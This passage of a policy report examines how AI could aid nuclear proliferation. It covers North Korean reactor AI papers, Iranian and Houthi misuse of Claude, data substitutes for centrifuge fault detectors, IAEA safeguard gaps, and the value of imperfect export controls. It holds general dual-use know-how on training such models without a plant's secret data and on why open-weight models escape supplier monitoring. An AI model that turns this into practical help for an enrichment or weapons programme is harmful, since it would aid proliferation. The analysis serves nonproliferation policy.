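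North Korean researchers have openly published one nuclear application of AI. In a paper dated April 2021, Ho Il Mun, So Chol and others at Kim Il-sung University used a genetic algorithm to work out how to arrange fuel in a pressurised water reactor. The algorithm generates many arrangements, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats the process. The researchers reported that their version found good arrangements faster than the others they compared it with, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

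The paper is about safety and output in a 1,000-megawatt power reactor, far larger than any in North Korea. The reactor's fuel layout resembles a South Korean design, so the researchers may have worked from foreign information. They also study how fuel changes as it burns, which matters for plutonium production, so 38 North recommends watching their work. But the paper is not evidence that North Korea uses AI to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or design weapons.

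North Korean state media also reported in 2020 on an AI system that monitors vibration in hydroelectric turbines. The system is technically similar to a fault detector for a pump or centrifuge. The report suggests that North Korean engineers can build such tools, but 38 North reports no use of them in an enrichment plant.

Sanctions have not completely isolated North Korea's AI researchers. In November 2016 the UN Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, yet someone at Kim Il-sung University co-wrote AI papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. 38 North links this person to North Korean research on battle simulation by a matching name in a publication database, which suggests a connection but does not prove it. How much talent and technology the country gets from abroad is still uncertain, according to 38 North's *North Korea's International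 Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

The recent evidence on Iran concerns uses of AI other than nuclear work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and sorts them into seven areas of harm, none of which is nuclear work. The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals* reports that Iranian users asked Claude to help track American naval forces, profile Israelis and monitor Iranian dissidents.

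We can infer little from the lack of a nuclear case, because Anthropic can see only how people use its own model. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* warns that Iran can run downloaded open-weight models on its own computers, where no supplier can monitor them. An engineer who trained a small fault detector at an Iranian enrichment plant would not need a commercial model.

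A case from Yemen may tell us more about what AI could change. A weapons engineering group in Houthi-held territory used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. When a test apparently failed, the group used AI to investigate why. The group also built simulation tools that would still work if it lost access to Claude. Anthropic found no evidence of an operational weapon.

Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on proliferation, partly because tacit knowledge is hard to transfer and partly because AI also helps people trying to detect secret programmes. A model that can discuss a failed test with an engineer weakens the first reason. However, a rocket is much simpler than an enrichment plant, and an engineer with a model's advice would still need a machine shop and manual skill.

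### Getting by without another plant's data

A state that cannot get another country's plant records can use its own, if it has a plant, and these would fit its machines better. Unreliable machines even help by providing more examples of failure. If 5% of 2,000 centrifuges failed each year, the operator would collect 100 examples a year, whereas the operator of a well-maintained cooling pump may wait years for one.

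Simulation can supply some of the missing fault data, but someone has to check the simulator against a real machine, as the developers who simulated pump faults did. A state without centrifuges cannot check a centrifuge simulator this way. It could build a few test centrifuges and run them until they break, but that takes time and materials, and other countries could detect the work.

Some of the science has been published. According to Laufer, Khan's laboratory began publishing papers on centrifuge design in 1987, including information that the United States and European countries would normally classify. The 2002 enrichment research that He and Degtyarev cite is also public. Such papers can help an engineer build a simulation, but they are much less likely to contain months of sensor readings from before a breakdown.

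Engineers can also build known physics into a model so that it needs fewer examples. In many pumps, for instance, pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed. A model that already includes this rule has only one number to estimate and can do so from a handful of readings. A model without it needs readings at many different speeds. During training, a developer can penalise any prediction that breaks a known equation:

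total error = error on the measurements + λ × violation of the equations

Here λ sets how much weight the physics gets. The computer can calculate the second term for conditions that nobody has measured, so the equations replace some of the missing data.

Textbook equations work better for modelling healthy machines than failing ones, because they do not include defects such as a bad weld or a bearing that one workshop always makes slightly too rough. The French team that predicted failures in nuclear equipment relied on people who knew how it failed, and a new programme has few such people.

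Another shortcut is transfer learning, in which a developer retrains a model built for one task on a smaller set of examples for another. 38 North points out that the developer does not need the original training data. A model trained on ordinary industrial centrifuges, which are not on the export lists, could be retrained for enrichment. The developer would still need to obtain the smaller set of enrichment examples.

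Secret plant data still has some value despite these substitutes, especially data on rare failures. But with the substitutes available, withholding the data is unlikely to stop a determined state altogether.

### Four possible users

Controls on data have the least effect on a state with working plants, because it produces the data itself. Controls on computing do little more to hinder it, since one chip can train a fault detector in about a minute. Limits on large computers may still slow the state's weapons simulations, and export rules may keep it from buying special materials and parts.

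AI that only makes an existing plant run better would also save such a state only a modest amount of time. If it raised a secret plant's output by 5%, the plant would produce a year's worth of enriched uranium about 17 days sooner. The more serious danger is that the state uses experience from a declared plant in a hidden one. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* warns that Iran could do this with the skill it has gained in its declared programme, and that more powerful centrifuges would make secret sites smaller and easier to hide.

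A state without plants can't generate the records itself, so secrecy law and export rules do keep those records from it. But a fault detector is useless until the state has centrifuges to monitor, and it may be able to build those without anyone's secrets. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The National Security Archive (2012) published a declassified American report, more than fifty years old, which concluded that building a small secret centrifuge plant would generally not be too difficult.

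Kemp's argument concerns simple centrifuges. Foreign data would be more useful to a state that wanted an advanced machine, so governments could delay that state more by withholding the data.

Controls on enrichment data and chips would do little to stop a non-state group. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, explain that such a group might be able to make a crude bomb from public information, so its main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. The most important protections are therefore armed guards, barriers and secure computer systems at the sites that hold the material.

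Such a group would also want different data. Lackner and Kara consulted nuclear security specialists and AI developers, who expected AI to help mainly with choosing a target and planning an attack, using public details of a site's layout and security. This makes rules like Britain's on Sensitive Nuclear Information more relevant than Part 810. Some of the specialists doubted that the newest models add much, since older software could also search large amounts of text. Filters and tests on general-purpose models may help against this group, but not if it uses an open-weight model.

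Export licensing is designed to stop a legitimate customer from diverting what it receives. Officials can examine the customer, demand written assurances and forbid it to pass the technology on, and the customer risks losing future supplies if it breaks its promise. These measures are most effective before delivery, because a customer that has a model can copy it from its declared plant to a secret one in seconds, and the supplier would probably never find out.

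A supplier that keeps the model's weights and only answers queries can cut off the customer, and it might notice readings from more machines than the customer is supposed to have. But many nuclear plants are not connected to outside networks, so they could not use such a service. Nor can this arrangement prevent employees from taking what they have learned to another site, as Khan did.

### What IAEA inspectors can count

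IAEA inspectors might catch a diverting customer if nuclear material went missing. Safeguards work much like an audit. A plant lists its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares the list with earlier reports, shipments and its own measurements. The central calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 450, it should have 1,050 left. If it has only 1,047, inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains the missing three kilograms.

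There is no such calculation for data. Someone who copies ten years of centrifuge records for a secret plant still has the originals, so nothing is missing. Safeguards give the IAEA no general authority to demand a training set, inspect a model's weights or search a data centre.

Even the Additional Protocol focuses on physical items. Albright finds technical data and assistance underrepresented in its annexes, although export control regimes treat them as essential. But the protocol requires a state to describe the nuclear fuel cycle research it funds or controls, so an AI project on enrichment might appear in a declaration if the state reported it honestly.

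Inspectors also need access to the country. According to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, inspectors were locked out of Iran in November 2026 and its stockpiles were unverified. New powers over computers would achieve little in a country that does not let inspectors use their existing powers over uranium.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers whether inspection could extend to AI elsewhere. Krawec took 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for an equivalent of each for AI models and computing. She considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would support it and how soon it could start.

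Krawec discusses three tools in detail. She rates a database of public information as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible because it depends on their willingness. She gives a low rating to a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material, because no international body has the power to require it.

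She had large general-purpose models in mind. For specialised nuclear models, a hardware inventory would work poorly even if such a body existed, because it might find a cluster of thousands of chips but would miss the one office computer that trained a centrifuge model.

The database is more promising, and the IAEA already has one. Its Open Source Information System searches the web for news, scientific papers and other material about nuclear activities, and takes in new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and predicts how relevant it is, and analysts then check the results. Adding search terms for AI in enrichment and reprocessing would take little effort and could bring in papers like the North Korean reactor study, but it would not reveal work that a state keeps secret.

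Voluntary reports would be more useful combined with the database than alone. Krawec attributes much of the strength of safeguards to comparing information from states, inspections and other sources. If a country's scientists published on AI for enrichment but its declaration left the project out, the agency could ask the country about the omission.

### Are leaky controls worth having?

One response to all these gaps is for governments to stop relying on controls. MIT News reports that Kemp found existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. He would put more effort into changing why states want nuclear weapons. Jenkins describes this as rebalancing policy away from too much dependence on restricting supply.

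Kemp's evidence is strong against the claim that technology controls can keep centrifuges out of reach for good. But a control that a state eventually gets around may still delay it, and a longer secret programme gives others more time to find it. If the chance of discovery is q each year, the chance that someone discovers a programme lasting T years before it finishes is

1 − (1 − q)^T

Suppose q, the yearly chance of discovery, is 15%. A four-year programme then has a 48% chance of being discovered, and a six-year programme has a 62% chance. If AI shortened the four-year programme by three months, its chance of discovery would fall to about 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an imperfect control can be worth having. They also suggest that keeping a fault detector from a secret programme is worth much less than delaying its centrifuges by two years.

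Khan's network shows how detection can work. Its customers needed the same distinctive parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. According to Montgomery, the United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. In October 2003 they were able to intercept the ship *BBC China* because they had tracked its cargo from the factory. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. The interception was probably not the only reason it did so, since it may have wanted the programme partly to bargain with.

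Data offer fewer such opportunities, because nobody has to ship them. A refused licence application or an unusual download from a secure room may still reveal what someone is seeking. Montgomery makes a similar point about digital designs for 3D-printed parts, which are easy to send but reveal the recipient's intentions if intercepted.

Authorities also have to act on what they detect. Dutch and American officials suspected Khan for years, and their decision to keep watching left him free to build a plant in Pakistan and then supply other countries. Waiting would be even riskier with a stolen dataset, because the authorities could not later seize every copy as they seized the parts on the *BBC China*.
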